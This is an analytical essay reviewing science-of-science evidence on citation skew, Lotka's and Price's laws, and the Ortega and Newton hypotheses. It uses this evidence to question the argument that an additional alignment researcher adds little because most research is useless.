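# How much average research adds: evidence from the science of science and what it implies for alignment researchers

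## The question: what an ordinary researcher adds

The science of science studies how scientists choose problems, how credit and money spread among them, and which results later work builds on. One of its oldest disputes is over how much the ordinary researcher adds. One view is that a few exceptional people produce most of a field's progress, and most of the others could stop work without much loss. The rival view is that exceptional work depends on a great deal of modest work, much of it by people who are now forgotten. The answer affects how governments should distribute research money and whether a given person should go into research.

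The dispute has lately become practical in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. People deciding whether to enter the field, or whether to pay others to enter it, meet the argument that most work in any field is useless, that most alignment work is useless too because alignment is a field like any other, and that one more alignment researcher will therefore add little. A commenter on Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a grantmaker's post about drawing more people into AI safety, made the first two claims almost in those words. The commenter also thought further technical alignment work was unlikely to make a big difference, but did not base that judgement on the first two claims.

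### Average, median and marginal contribution

The argument starts with the typical piece of work and draws a conclusion about an additional person, using "useless" for both even though they are different things. The average contribution in a field is its total value divided by the number of its researchers (or papers). The median contribution is the value of the researcher or paper in the middle of the ranking. The marginal contribution is what the field gains from one more researcher, grant or paper, compared with the same field without it.

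In a hypothetical field of ten researchers, one produces 91 units of value and the other nine produce 1 unit each. The average contribution is 10 units but the median is 1, so someone who picks a researcher at random and finds the work unimpressive will usually be right. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of the items accounts for a large share of the total. People who call most research useless often have this kind of distribution in mind. For instance, the AI researcher leogao, in *leogao's Shortform*, describes research impact as extremely long-tailed and thinks most well-executed research is useless because it went in the wrong direction.

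None of this determines how much one more researcher adds. Suppose an eleventh researcher joins, and everyone's output is proportional to the time they put in.

| The eleventh researcher... | Field's total afterwards | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| solves a problem that one of the ten would have solved anyway | 100 | 0 |
| does a modest piece of work that nobody else would have done | 101 | 1 |
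| has one chance in ten of producing 91 units, and otherwise produces 1 | 110 in expectation | 10 |
| produces 1 unit but uses up 2 per cent of the top researcher's time | 99.18 | −0.82 |
| produces 1 unit and builds an instrument that makes the top researcher 20 per cent more productive | 119.2 | 19.2 |

The row with a marginal contribution of 10 is the strongest counterexample to the argument. The newcomer's expected output is 0.1 × 91 + 0.9 × 1 = 10, the field's average. The newcomer has a 90% chance of being another 1-unit researcher, in which case an observer looking back will call the hire a poor one. The expected value at the time of hiring is still 10. Even in a field where most work is nearly worthless, the expected gain from each person who joins can therefore equal the field's full average.

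That result depends on two conditions. First, nobody can tell beforehand who will produce the 91 units. If a hiring committee could tell, it would already have hired that person, and the next candidate would add only 1 unit. Second, the field must still have discoveries of that size left to make. If only one was ever within reach, the eleventh researcher might make it instead of the present star, but the field would produce 101 units either way.

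Duplication also reduces the star's marginal contribution. Suppose that without the star, a colleague would have dropped a 1-unit project and made the same great discovery a few months later. The nine remaining researchers would have produced 91 + 8 = 99 units, so the star, with a record of 91, added only 1 unit and a few months' head start. We therefore can't infer how much a researcher adds to what the field ends up knowing from their share of the credit, whether it is large or small.

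A growing field may have to draw on people less suited to it than those already there, which would lower the average. In the toy field, adding a 1-unit researcher raises the total but lowers the average from 10 to about 9.2. *AI safety undervalues founders* predicts that a larger AI safety field would have more impact overall even if the average quality of its researchers were lower. It also questions whether the average has to fall, since most smart people do not yet work on AI safety. If people have stayed out because they lacked money or a visa, or did not know about the field, new entrants may be as good as earlier ones.

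The value a researcher adds can easily be negative, and the example in the table is a mild one. Newcomers need supervisors, referees and grants that the field could use elsewhere, and a wrong result can waste years of other people's work if they believe it.

### What a citation records

Nobody can directly observe the value of research, so much of the literature counts citations instead. A work's citation count is the number of later works that list it as a reference. Commercial databases such as the Science Citation Index and Elsevier's Scopus link papers to the works they cite, which lets researchers count citations across whole fields.

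Researchers are expected to cite the work they use, so a paper's reference list roughly shows what went into it. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants*, use this reasoning to treat citations as a sign of influence. They concede that a single paper can be cited for trivial reasons, but they expect such cases to average out over large numbers.

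In *Shoddy research*, the science journalist Bernard Dixon (1972) listed several motives for citing that have little to do with influence: authors want to flatter a colleague, give weight to their own work, or show that they know the literature. If these motives scatter citations at random, a large enough sample cancels their effect. But if authors habitually cite the famous scientist and leave out the technician who made the apparatus work, a larger sample will have the same gap. Bornmann and colleagues admit a problem of this kind in their own comparison. Ortega's claim was about experimental science, where much of the help a researcher receives is technical support that is never published. Newton was speaking as a theoretician, and the work theoreticians rely on is more likely to appear in print.

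Even a flawless citation count would record only use by other authors, not truth or social value. A mistaken paper gathers citations both from those who believe it and from those who refute it. A clinical trial may change how thousands of doctors treat their patients, though most of those doctors will never write a paper that could cite it. An uncited report of a failed experiment may have saved a reader from repeating it. People often treat "uncited" as if it meant "worthless", and *Myth busted* asks academics to stop passing on amusing horror stories about useless research until they have looked hard at the evidence behind them.

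Citation counts also don't measure marginal contribution, and this gap matters more here than the others. If a hundred authors cite a result that a second laboratory would have published a month later, the first laboratory's work gave the field that result only a month sooner.

### The three hypotheses

Writers on this question usually take one of three positions, which Bornmann and colleagues compare. The Ortega hypothesis is that science advances largely through the modest work of many ordinary researchers. The Newton hypothesis is that advances rest mostly on earlier work by a small elite. It is named for Newton's remark that he saw further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Turner and Chubin proposed the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, that scientific success owes much to chance, so elite and ordinary researchers differ less than their records suggest. The name refers to the biblical verse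 in which the race is not to the swift, because time and chance happen to everyone.

Suppose the toy field lost its nine 1-unit researchers. If the Newton hypothesis holds, its output would fall by about 9 units, because the star built on the work of other stars. If the Ortega hypothesis holds, it would fall by far more, because some of the star's 91 units depended on measurements, methods and minor results that the nine supplied. The Ecclesiastes hypothesis concerns why this person and not another produced the 91. Under this hypothesis, a different one of the ten might come out on top if the same decade were run again. This hypothesis is compatible with either of the others. For example, great work might rest almost wholly on earlier great work while luck decided who did it.

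Bornmann and colleagues observe that equal block grants to institutions fit the Ortega hypothesis better, while concentrating money on top scientists suits the Newton hypothesis. If success is mostly luck, a past success is weak evidence of the next one, which is a reason to spread the money. But none of these three positions is enough to determine how much one more ordinary researcher adds. Even if the Ortega hypothesis is true, a field may already have all the ordinary researchers it can use, so one more would add nothing. And if the Newton hypothesis is true but a field can't recognise its future elite, it has to admit many people to get those few.

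### Ortega's remark in its place

In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". Some English writers prefer "fabulously mediocre" because his Spanish adverb was *fabulosamente*. He meant the remark as a complaint, and it comes in a chapter called "The Barbarism of 'Specialisation'". The book attacks what he called the mass-man, a self-satisfied type that he found in every social class and thought now dominated European life, and the scientist was his leading example.

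In his account, educated people at the start of the nineteenth century still had some grasp of knowledge as a whole. Each generation after them knew a narrower range, until by about 1890 the typical investigator knew only a small corner of one science and dismissed wider curiosity as dilettantism. Yet these people kept discovering new facts, which he attributed to mechanisation. The methods of physics and biology had become so solid that a researcher could shut himself up in one small section of a science, apply its methods as one runs a machine, and get plentiful results without a rigorous idea of what they meant. He compared the scientist in the laboratory to a bee in its cell and a turnspit dog in its wheel. A fair amount of the labour, he thought, was "mechanical work of the mind" that almost anyone could do.

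Ortega thought the specialists' success was dangerous. Because a specialist has made real discoveries, he becomes confident about politics and art, where he is as ignorant as anybody. Ortega thought science suffers too, because it sometimes needs someone to unify it again, and specialists cannot. He wrote that Einstein had to steep himself in Kant and Mach before he could reach his own synthesis. In Ortega's view, exceptional minds build the framework and mediocre ones work inside it. The Ortega hypothesis keeps only the part about the mediocre. He gave no data for that part, but called their contribution an undeniable fact and went straight on to explain it.

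Later readers took the remark as encouragement. Dixon, writing in 1972, called it an inspiring message that gives solace to the lowly, then declared it false based on a new citation study of physicists by Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole. He then asked why, if only a minority of scientists are productive, the numbers of the rest should not be curbed. This is an earlier form of the alignment argument, and it has the same gap. Research may not depend on the people whose work goes uncited, but a cut in numbers has to be made before anyone knows whose work that will be. In the toy field, dismissing the nine 1-unit researchers after their results are in loses 9 units, provided the star did not need them, while dismissing nine of the ten at random beforehand loses 90 on average.

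Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this question. Citation counts can show how unequally credit is distributed, and reference lists can show whether the most influential papers draw on ordinary ones. Tracing a medicine back through the research behind it gives some idea of how many people a useful product needed. Audits of research waste, the value lost through avoidable faults in a study's question, design, publication or reporting, can show how much poor work would have been useful with better practice. Natural experiments, in which some outside event changes who does research or who gets money, come closest to measuring a marginal contribution directly. Comparisons of large and small fields can show whether progress keeps pace with the number of researchers, and tests of prediction can show whether anyone could have picked the 91-unit researcher in advance.

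## Counts of papers and citations

In the toy field, the star held 91% of the total value. Real publication records are also very unequal, but how unequal depends on whether we count papers or citations, and whether we rank papers or people.

### Papers per researcher

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists in part of the index to *Chemical Abstracts*, and did the same for physicists using a historical table of discoveries. The number of authors with a given number of papers fell roughly with the square of that number. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. If this pattern, known as Lotka's law, holds exactly, 61% of authors publish only once.

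Later counts often show a steeper fall. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, counted the papers that authors in several disciplines published during 1999 and found an exponent of about 3.5 instead of 2, so authors with twice the output were about eleven times rarer instead of four times. *MASLD and sarcopenia research (2012–2025)*, a survey of papers on fatty liver disease and muscle loss, reports a close fit to Lotka's exponent of 2, but also that over 85% of authors had only one paper. These two results are inconsistent, because 85% requires an exponent slightly above 3.

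In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of a field's papers come from the square root of the number of its authors. In a field of 10,000 authors, 100 people would write half of the literature. This follows from Lotka's law only if some authors write thousands of papers each. If nobody writes more than 200, the top 100 authors write about a quarter of the papers.

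Output in a field can be much less concentrated than Price's law predicts. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* covers 2,426 publications by 14,660 researchers. Price's law predicts that about 121 of them produced half of the publications, but the 309 researchers with three or more publications contributed less than a quarter. Papers in this field have long author lists, and most authors appear only once or twice, so a small core cannot account for as much of the total.

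In 1957, the physicist William Shockley compared staff within individual research laboratories, which removed some of the differences between institutions and between full-time and occasional researchers. Some people still published at least fifty times as fast as others. Publication rates were roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve.

The inequality does not depend much on the field either. Ruiz-Castillo Ucelay and Costas (2014), in *The skewness of scientific productivity*, compared 17.2 million authors in 30 broad fields. The distributions of productivity had very similar shapes across fields, whether each co-author received full credit for a paper or a share of it.

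### Citations per paper

Citations are spread unevenly even within one journal. In *Why the impact factor of journals should not be used* (1997), the biologist Per Seglen criticized judging articles by their journal's impact factor, the average number of citations its recent articles receive. He found that the most cited 15% of articles received 50% of the citations, and the most cited half received 90%. Very few articles were close to the average.

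Radicchi and colleagues asked whether this skew has the same shape in every field. Raw counts differ greatly between fields. Articles from 1999 averaged 38.67 citations in developmental biology and 5.97 in mathematics. But when they divided each article's count by the average for its field and year, the distributions for different fields were nearly identical. A single lognormal distribution with a log-variance (the variance of the logarithm of the citation count) of 1.3 fitted all of them reasonably well.

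That one number is enough to work out how concentrated citations are. Let σ be the square root of the log-variance, here about 1.14. If we plot the logarithm of each paper's citations, we get a bell curve. If we then weight each paper by its citations, we get a second bell curve of the same width, moved to the right by σ standard deviations. The share of citations held by the top fraction p of papers is the part of this second curve that lies above the cut-off for the top p:

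share of citations = Φ(σ − z)

Here z is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the centre of the original curve, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve below x standard deviations. For the top 10%, z is 1.28, so the share is Φ(1.14 − 1.28) = Φ(−0.14), or about 44%. For the top half, z is 0 and the share is Φ(1.14), about 87%, which leaves 13% for the bottom half.

In a lognormal distribution of citations with σ² = 1.3, the median paper has e^(−σ²/2) ≈ 0.52 times the average number of citations, and about 72% of papers are below the average.

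Radicchi and colleagues' estimates for separate fields ranged from 1.0 to 1.8. The same formula shows how much this matters.

| | Log-variance 1.0 (e.g. microbiology) | Log-variance 1.3 (all fields together) | Log-variance 1.8 (anaesthesiology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Share of the top 10% | 39% | 44% | 52% |
| Share of the top 20% | 56% | 62% | 69% |
| Share of the bottom half | 16% | 13% | 9% |
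| Median as a fraction of the mean | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The middle column gives the top 15% of papers about 54% of citations and the top half 87%, which is close to Seglen's figures. It is further from the popular rule that 20% of papers get 80% of citations, which Dorta-González and Santana-Jiménez (2018), in *Characterizing the highly cited articles*, repeat as well known. For the top 20% to get 80%, the log-variance would have to be about 2.8, more than twice the fitted value. Mixing fields with different citation habits adds some inequality, but Crespo, Li and Ruiz–Castillo (2013), in *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality*, estimated that differences between 22 broad fields accounted for only 14% of citation inequality in 4.4 million articles.

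Other researchers agree that fields resemble each other but disagree about how closely. Ruiz-Castillo, Ortuño-Ortin and colleagues, in *The Skewness of Science in 219 Sub-Fields and a Number of Aggregates*, studied 3.7 million articles and found that citation distributions had extraordinarily similar shapes across fields. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested Radicchi and colleagues' claim on a larger scale and rejected it as a rule for all fields. They found that many fields were fairly similar, but there were quite a few exceptions. So 44% is a reasonable first guess for a field nobody has measured, but it could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

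How unequal citation counts look also depends on how long papers have had to collect citations. *Science deserves to be judged by its contents, not by its wrapping*, which revisits Seglen's work, counted citations over only three years in three biomedical journals. The less cited half of the articles received roughly 20% of the citations, more than Seglen found. *Three decades of recombinant human growth hormone research in children* pools papers from 1996 to 2025, which averaged 24.5 citations, with a median of 9. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers have equal counts and close to 1 when one paper has nearly all the citations, was 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the lognormal curve above. Part of the difference comes from comparing papers that have had decades to collect citations with papers that came out last year. The coefficient was still 0.647 without the ten most cited papers,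 so the inequality is not due only to a few landmark papers.

### Papers that nobody cites

A lognormal curve cannot represent papers with zero citations, and Radicchi and colleagues fitted theirs only to papers with at least a tenth of their field's average citations. *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (2011) accounts for uncited papers by treating any value below half a citation as zero. In a field that averages 10 citations per paper, the curve then predicts that only about 2% of papers are uncited.

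The real share of papers that are never cited is higher, but much lower than many academics believe. Social Science Space's *How Few Papers Ever Get Cited* (2014) traced the often repeated figure of 90% to a 2007 overview of citation analysis and found that it had spread without any link to supporting research. The same was true of a later claim of about 60% for the social and natural sciences. In *How click-bait was transformed into “fact” through poor academic referencing practices* (2025), the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing, who also wrote *Myth busted*, blames academics who repeat such figures without checking them.

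In 2017 the journalist Richard Van Noorden investigated for *Nature* how many papers are never cited, using the Web of Science, a database of about 12,000 core journals. He found that fewer than 10% of recent papers are likely to remain uncited, according to Discover's *The sad world of uncited papers*. For papers by Nobel laureates the share was 0.3%, although an earlier estimate had put it at 10%. According to the extract in Slashdot's *The Science That's Never Been Cited*, 4% of biomedical papers from 2006 were still uncited, compared with 8% in chemistry and about 11% in physics. Humanities papers may go uncited much more often. Social Science Space cites one study in which four out of five were never cited.

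Van Noorden thought the true share of uncited papers was probably lower than 10%, because the Web of Science misses citations in other databases, books and patents. But it also leaves out thousands of journals, so it may miss papers that hardly anyone reads. He cautioned, in a passage that beSpacific reprints, that scientists may still pad their CVs with pointless papers.

The share of research that appears uncited also depends on what counts as a paper. *Myth busted* points out that uncited items in the databases are typically book reviews, conference abstracts, letters and editorials, which nobody expects other authors to cite. Including them exaggerates how much research goes unused.

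The uncited share has also fallen, from 20% for Web of Science papers published in 1980. Authors now write more papers and cite more works in each, which gives every earlier paper more chances to be cited. The fall therefore does not mean that the typical paper has become twice as useful.

The uncited papers have little effect on how concentrated citations are. If we add another 8% of papers with no citations to the lognormal field, the top tenth of papers' share of citations rises only from 44% to about 46%.

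### The top 1% of researchers

*Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) covers about 15.2 million Scopus author records for people who published between 1996 and 2011. Only 150,608 of these authors, or 1%, published in all sixteen years. They appeared on 41.7% of all papers and on 87.1% of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations. Their median was 94 papers and 1,536 citations, compared with one paper and 3 citations for everyone else.

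These numbers support the Newton hypothesis less strongly than they appear to, because they overstate the core's part in the work. A paper counts towards the 41.7% if even one of its authors is in the core, and the other 58.3% of papers had no core author. Ioannidis and colleagues report an average of 122.7 papers for core members and 4.9 for the rest, so we can estimate that the core filled about 20% of all author positions. That is still twenty times its share of the workforce, but only about half of 41.7%.

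The definition also leaves out people for reasons unrelated to their ability. It excludes the 18,346 people who started in 1997 and then published every year. Others stopped for a year to have a child, or lost their funding. Many worked in hospitals or companies, where people don't need to publish every year. Of all the author records, 58.2% had papers in only one year. Ioannidis and colleagues suspect that many of these belong to trainees or ancillary staff, and worry that research systems use millions of young scientists as cheap labour without offering them lasting careers. If a doctoral student does the experiments and the head of the laboratory is a co-author of every paper, the counts will show the head as a productive core member and the student as someone who published once.

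Steady publication may also be a result of success. A scientist with a famous paper can get grants and students more easily, and a scientist with enough students will probably publish every year. Among authors with fewer than 50 papers over the period, those who published every year had no visible advantage in citations over those who skipped one year, which suggests that unbroken publication means little in itself.

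In *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021), Nielsen and Andersen analyzed 26 million papers in the natural, health and agricultural sciences. They found that the most cited 1% of authors received 21% of citations in 2015, up from 14% in 2000, as Times Higher Education reported in *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021). Citations became much more concentrated in clinical medicine, while their concentration hardly changed in mathematics and chemistry.

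Larger teams might explain the top 1%'s gains, because each author of a twenty-author paper is credited with all its citations. Nielsen and Andersen repeated the analysis after dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors, and they separated out physics, where author lists can be enormous. The top 1% gained whether or not citations were divided this way. Over the same period, these elite scientists published more papers, while ordinary scientists joined larger collaborations but published slightly fewer. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, one of the pair said that huge teams, big data and better computational methods could all play a role, but that establishing the link would take more research.

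A rising share for the top 1% does not necessarily mean that newcomers find it harder to move up, because the ranking in any one year mixes new researchers with long-established ones. *Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers* (Sun, Caccioli and Livan, 2023) compares authors only with others who started in the same year. Among more than 5 million authors in 57 disciplines, inequality in early-career citations fell from the 1986 cohort to the 2003 cohort, then rose again. It also became easier to move up or down the ranking between the first and second five years of a career.

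This result also has weaknesses. Sun and colleagues could measure movement only for the roughly 20% of authors who were still publishing in their second five years. Measured inequality also tends to fall as papers and citations increase, even if the underlying chances stay the same. When citations are scarce, many authors have zero by bad luck, which makes the distribution look more unequal than it is. Still, the difference between the two studies shows that part of the elite's large share comes from long careers, which a newcomer may have too.

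### What produces the skew

Shockley had an explanation for the bell curve he found. He argued that to publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write well enough, make use of criticism, submit the paper and persist with the revisions. If output depends on the product of these eight abilities, a person who is 50% better than a colleague at each will publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as many papers.

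Multiplication also explains the lognormal shape. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. If each of eight independent factors is equally likely to be 1.5 times or 1/1.5 times its typical value, each adds (ln 1.5)² ≈ 0.16 to the log-variance. All eight together give about 1.3, the value Radicchi and colleagues found for citations.

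But the factors in this arithmetic don't have to be abilities. Suppose all scientists are equally good, and eight coin tosses per paper decide things like whether a rival publishes first, whether the topic becomes fashionable, and whether a sympathetic referee gets the manuscript. If each head multiplies the paper's citations by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, one paper in 256 gets eight heads and ends up with about 26 times the typical count. The distribution is the same as before, but the difference between the most and least cited papers is now entirely due to luck.

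Cumulative advantage is another possible cause. Researchers find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so a paper with many citations is easier to find and cite again. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), such winner-takes-all effects could make citations heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not, though other features of research would still make output unequal. People can benefit in the same way, when an early success brings a better job, better students and more attention to later work. The Matthew effect, the tendency of recognised scientists to get more credit for the same work because they are recognised, is one form of this. The next section describes a test of it.

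There is direct evidence that citations depend on more than content. Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022), in *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, compared the abstracts of nearly 20 million papers to see which countries were doing similar research. Countries at the centre of a field received more citations than the similarity of their work would predict, and the gap grew over time. Papers with similar abstracts can differ in quality, so some of the gap may be deserved, but probably not all of it.

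Dorta-González and Santana-Jiménez's comparison of the most cited 1% of articles with ordinary ones is harder to interpret. The highly cited articles had 25% more authors and 35% more references, and appeared in journals with much higher impact factors. They treat this as strong evidence that collaboration and prestigious journals bring citations. It could equally be that strong projects attract more collaborators and get into better journals, and their data cannot separate these explanations.

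Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, are more optimistic about what the shape of a distribution can reveal. They sort distributions of individual output into four categories and link each to a different process. For instance, they link a pure power law to what they call self-organised criticality, and a lognormal to "proportionate differentiation". If they are right, a good lognormal fit is evidence against some explanations, such as a process that adds equal amounts to everyone's output. But it does not identify what is being multiplied, since the eight abilities and the eight coin tosses fit equally well.

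To separate talent from luck, we need to see the same people more than once. If the factors are lasting traits, those who did best in one period should do best in the next. We examine how far this happens in the later section on predicting the best work. Even one author's papers differ widely in their citations, which stable talent cannot explain.

### From skew to marginal contribution

If a new paper comes from the same lognormal distribution as existing ones, it will probably get fewer citations than the average paper. But its expected count is still the average, which is almost twice the median. A funder who cuts half of a field's papers at random should therefore expect to lose half of its citations, not just the 13% that the bottom half receives. The skew alone is no reason to expect less than the average from an additional paper.

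Every citation a paper receives is an entry in some other paper's reference list, so a field's total number of citations depends on how many papers its members write and how long their reference lists are. A worthless paper with 40 references adds 40 citations to the total. An excellent paper may receive 500 citations, but most of them would otherwise have gone to other papers. The total therefore goes up whenever someone publishes a paper with references, whether or not the field has learned anything.

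Citations can be more or less unequal than the value of the papers they count. *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles* describes conditions in which a journal's average citation count is a better guide to an article's value than the article's own count, even though citations within the journal are highly skewed. This can happen if the articles are of similar value and much of the variation in their citations is noise. Citations can also understate differences in value. A discovery that saves millions of lives might be worth a million times as much as a routine paper but have only a hundred times as many citations.

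We also can't use the counts to decide between the Newton and Ortega hypotheses, since the bottom half of papers has 13% of citations whether or not the top half depended on it. The counts also don't show what people who published once did afterward. Some of them learned to do research and then used that skill at a hospital or company, where Scopus would not record the results.

Finally, suppose a problem has ten plausible solutions, only one of which works, and ten equally good researchers try one each. Everybody cites the paper on the method that works and nobody cites the other nine, although each researcher began with the same one-in-ten chance of finding a solution the field would otherwise lack. Now suppose an eleventh researcher tries a method that one of the nine has already shown to fail. That paper is also uncited, but the field would have been no worse off without it.

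## Reference lists and the Ortega hypothesis

Citation totals show how often a paper was cited but not by whom. The Ortega hypothesis concerns whether the people behind a field's most important work draw on ordinary colleagues, so the natural test is to see whose work appears in the reference lists of their papers.

### The study of 84 physicists

The sociologists Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole carried out this test in physics and concluded in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) that relatively few physicists produce the work on which later discoveries build.

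Nintil, a blog that covers science funding, describes their method and quotes long passages from the paper. They took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists, identified who wrote the works it cited, and asked how many of those authors belonged to the profession's elite, which they defined in three ways.

| Definition of the elite | Share of the comparison group | Share of references received | References per head, relative to everyone else |
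|---|---|---|---|
| Works at one of the top nine departments | 21% | 60% | 5.6 times |
| Has at least one honorific award | 26% | 70% | 6.6 times |
| Has more than 60 citations in a given period | 8% | 43% | 8.7 times |

The last column follows from the other two. For the top departments it is (60 ÷ 21) ÷ (40 ÷ 79), or about 5.6.

The row with the largest ratio is the weakest evidence. Highly cited physicists by definition appear in many reference lists, so any sample of reference lists will be full of them, even if the papers are trivial. On a lognormal curve with a log-variance of 1.3, which roughly fits citations to papers in many fields, the top 8% hold Φ(1.14 − 1.41), or about 40%, of all citations. That curve describes papers, not people, but it suggests that the skew alone could produce a figure close to 43%. The rows for departments and awards are not circular by definition, though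 universities and prize committees favour people with many citations.

Cole and Cole also looked at the reference lists of papers in the journal *Physical Review*, both the ten most cited and some with far fewer citations. Both kinds of paper cited the elite out of proportion to its numbers. The Coles took this as further evidence that even physicists who produce minor work depend mainly on a small elite.

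The same data show considerable use of work by less prominent physicists. Physicists outside the top nine departments received 40% of the references, and those without any award received 30%. According to Nintil, the Coles themselves estimated that 15–20% of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite. If that work was indispensable, the elite could not have managed alone.

Researchers who used the same method in other fields reached similar conclusions. The reference lists of five of the most cited articles in sociology included few average scholars, and a test in criminology also went against the Ortega hypothesis. But the sociology sample was very small.

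### Whether minor contributors are replaceable

Cole and Cole argued that many other people could have done the minor work in the reference lists, not that the work was unnecessary. In a passage that Nintil quotes, they say it would be hard to replace Murray Gell-Mann, the theorist who proposed quarks, but much easier to replace a scientist whom Gell-Mann cited once. The cited scientist has more "functional equivalents". They said the same of laboratory technicians, whose tasks are often vital but within the ability of many people.

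This is an argument about marginal contribution, which reference lists cannot measure. It is reasonable when only one person leaves. Suppose a great discovery needs a measurement that any of five physicists could make. If one of them leaves physics, the other four can still make it. But if a government halves the number of physicists at random, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five go. If the discovery needs ten such measurements, each of which a different five physicists could make, the chance that at least one becomes impossible is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or about 27%. The remaining physicists will also have to drop other work to make the measurements. People who are replaceable in a large field become less replaceable as it shrinks, so the argument supports a small cut much better than a large one.

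Nintil illustrates the case for a large cut with an example of three top researchers and a hundred others. Each top researcher cites work by a different ten of the hundred, and nobody cites the other seventy, so the field could lose those seventy and get the same results. But as with the cut Dixon suggested, a funder would have to choose the seventy before anyone had written the papers.

Cole and Cole argued in response that university departments could recognise applicants with high potential, and that the elite mostly trains its own successors. Nine universities had awarded doctorates to 69% of the members of the US National Academy of Sciences and 80% of American Nobel laureates. Most physicists with heavily cited work had doctorates from the top 20 departments. On these figures, the country could close many weaker doctoral programmes and lose few future stars. But 31% of the Academy's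 members had earned their doctorates elsewhere, and the figures cannot show whether the nine universities trained their students better or simply admitted the most promising ones.

They also pointed to the small readership of ordinary papers. Of the articles that *Physical Review* published in 1963, 80% had four citations or fewer in the 1966 Science Citation Index, and 47% had one or none. But that index covers a single year, so a paper cited once a year for two decades would fall among the 47%.

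From this evidence they tentatively proposed training fewer physicists and giving more resources to those who remained. According to Nintil, this would have meant halving the number of physics doctorates. Their main worry was that a shrinking field would put off the brightest students, who have other careers open to them, and so lose some of its future elite as well as borderline applicants. But they also thought a better balance between supply and demand might make physics more attractive, since new doctorates already struggled to find jobs. Stephen Cole gave up the inference in 1985, after he and a colleague had followed physicists hired in years of growth and decline.

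### A test on 868,000 papers

Highly cited papers appear often in reference lists by definition, so finding them there proves little. Bornmann and colleagues therefore compared the reference lists of important papers with those of ordinary ones. If all authors drew on the literature in the same way, both sets of lists would contain the same mixture of highly cited and less cited papers.

They started with about 868,000 articles and conference papers published in 2003. To exclude obscure sources, they used only the 6,578 journals that appeared both in Scopus and in its older competitor, the Science Citation Index and its social science counterpart. They then looked up the papers cited in these articles, going back to 1996, when Scopus's reliable citation data began, which gave about 9.8 million references. They counted the citations each paper, citing or cited, received in the five years after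 publication and placed it in one of six classes: the top 1%, the rest of the top 5%, the rest of the top 10%, the rest of the top quarter, the rest of the top half, and the bottom half.

Under their version of the Ortega hypothesis, top papers and middling papers should cite middling work equally often. Under the Newton hypothesis, top papers should cite earlier top papers more often than other papers do. Under the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, there should be no systematic link between a paper's impact and the impact of the works it cites.

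The Newton hypothesis fit the data best in all four broad fields they studied. Top-1% papers cited other top-1% papers more than lower-impact papers did, and the lower a paper's impact, the larger the share of middling work in its references. Nintil reads the life sciences graph as showing that more than half of the references in top-1% papers were to other top-1% papers, compared with somewhat above 20% for life science papers in general.

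| Field | Papers from 2003 | References studied | References to journals in Scopus | Share of references to top-1% papers, all authors | Gap between top and ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 248,812 | 3.8 million | 43% | over 20% | large |
| Health sciences | 210,758 | 2.4 million | 31% | over 20% | large |
| Physical sciences | 366,974 | 3.3 million | 31% | under 20% | much smaller |
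| Social sciences | 41,095 | 0.3 million | 3% | under 10% | smallest |

Bornmann and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the weaker pattern in the physical and social sciences. Scopus may have missed the important works, because social scientists often publish in books and in languages other than English. The 3% of references that Scopus did cover are a poor basis for conclusions about social scientists. Alternatively, social scientists may belong to many separate schools of thought that pay little attention to one another, so no group of papers is essential reading for all of them.

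They also considered whether lazy researchers cite whatever is already famous, so they repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002. Most researchers who published in 2003 were writing in 2002 or earlier and could not have known which 2002 papers would become highly cited. The results hardly changed. Those researchers did know, however, which 2002 papers came from famous laboratories or had appeared in *Nature*.

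The check also doesn't rule out that causation runs the other way. Suppose a 2003 paper becomes famous and thousands of researchers read it. Some of them find a modest 2002 paper in its reference list and cite that too. Within five years the modest paper may be in the top 1% because the famous paper cited it. The analysis would then count this as one top researcher building on the work of another, although the second was an ordinary researcher in 2002.

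Another difficulty is that Bornmann and colleagues appear to have ranked papers within the four broad fields and not within each speciality. The life sciences, for example, include both ecology and molecular biology. If papers in one speciality usually collect more citations and mostly cite one another, highly cited papers will cite highly cited papers even if nobody favours the elite. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the physical sciences combine mathematics with chemistry and engineering, yet the pattern there was weaker. Self-citation by research groups may also have contributed to the pattern. Bornmann and colleagues could not remove self-citations, but they refer to earlier research in which self-citations did not explain the link.

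They suggest that funders might do best to concentrate money on groups that have already published high-impact papers, especially in the life and health sciences. But they acknowledge that a notable share of the references in top papers was to medium-impact work, and that they could not tell whether the discoveries depended on it.

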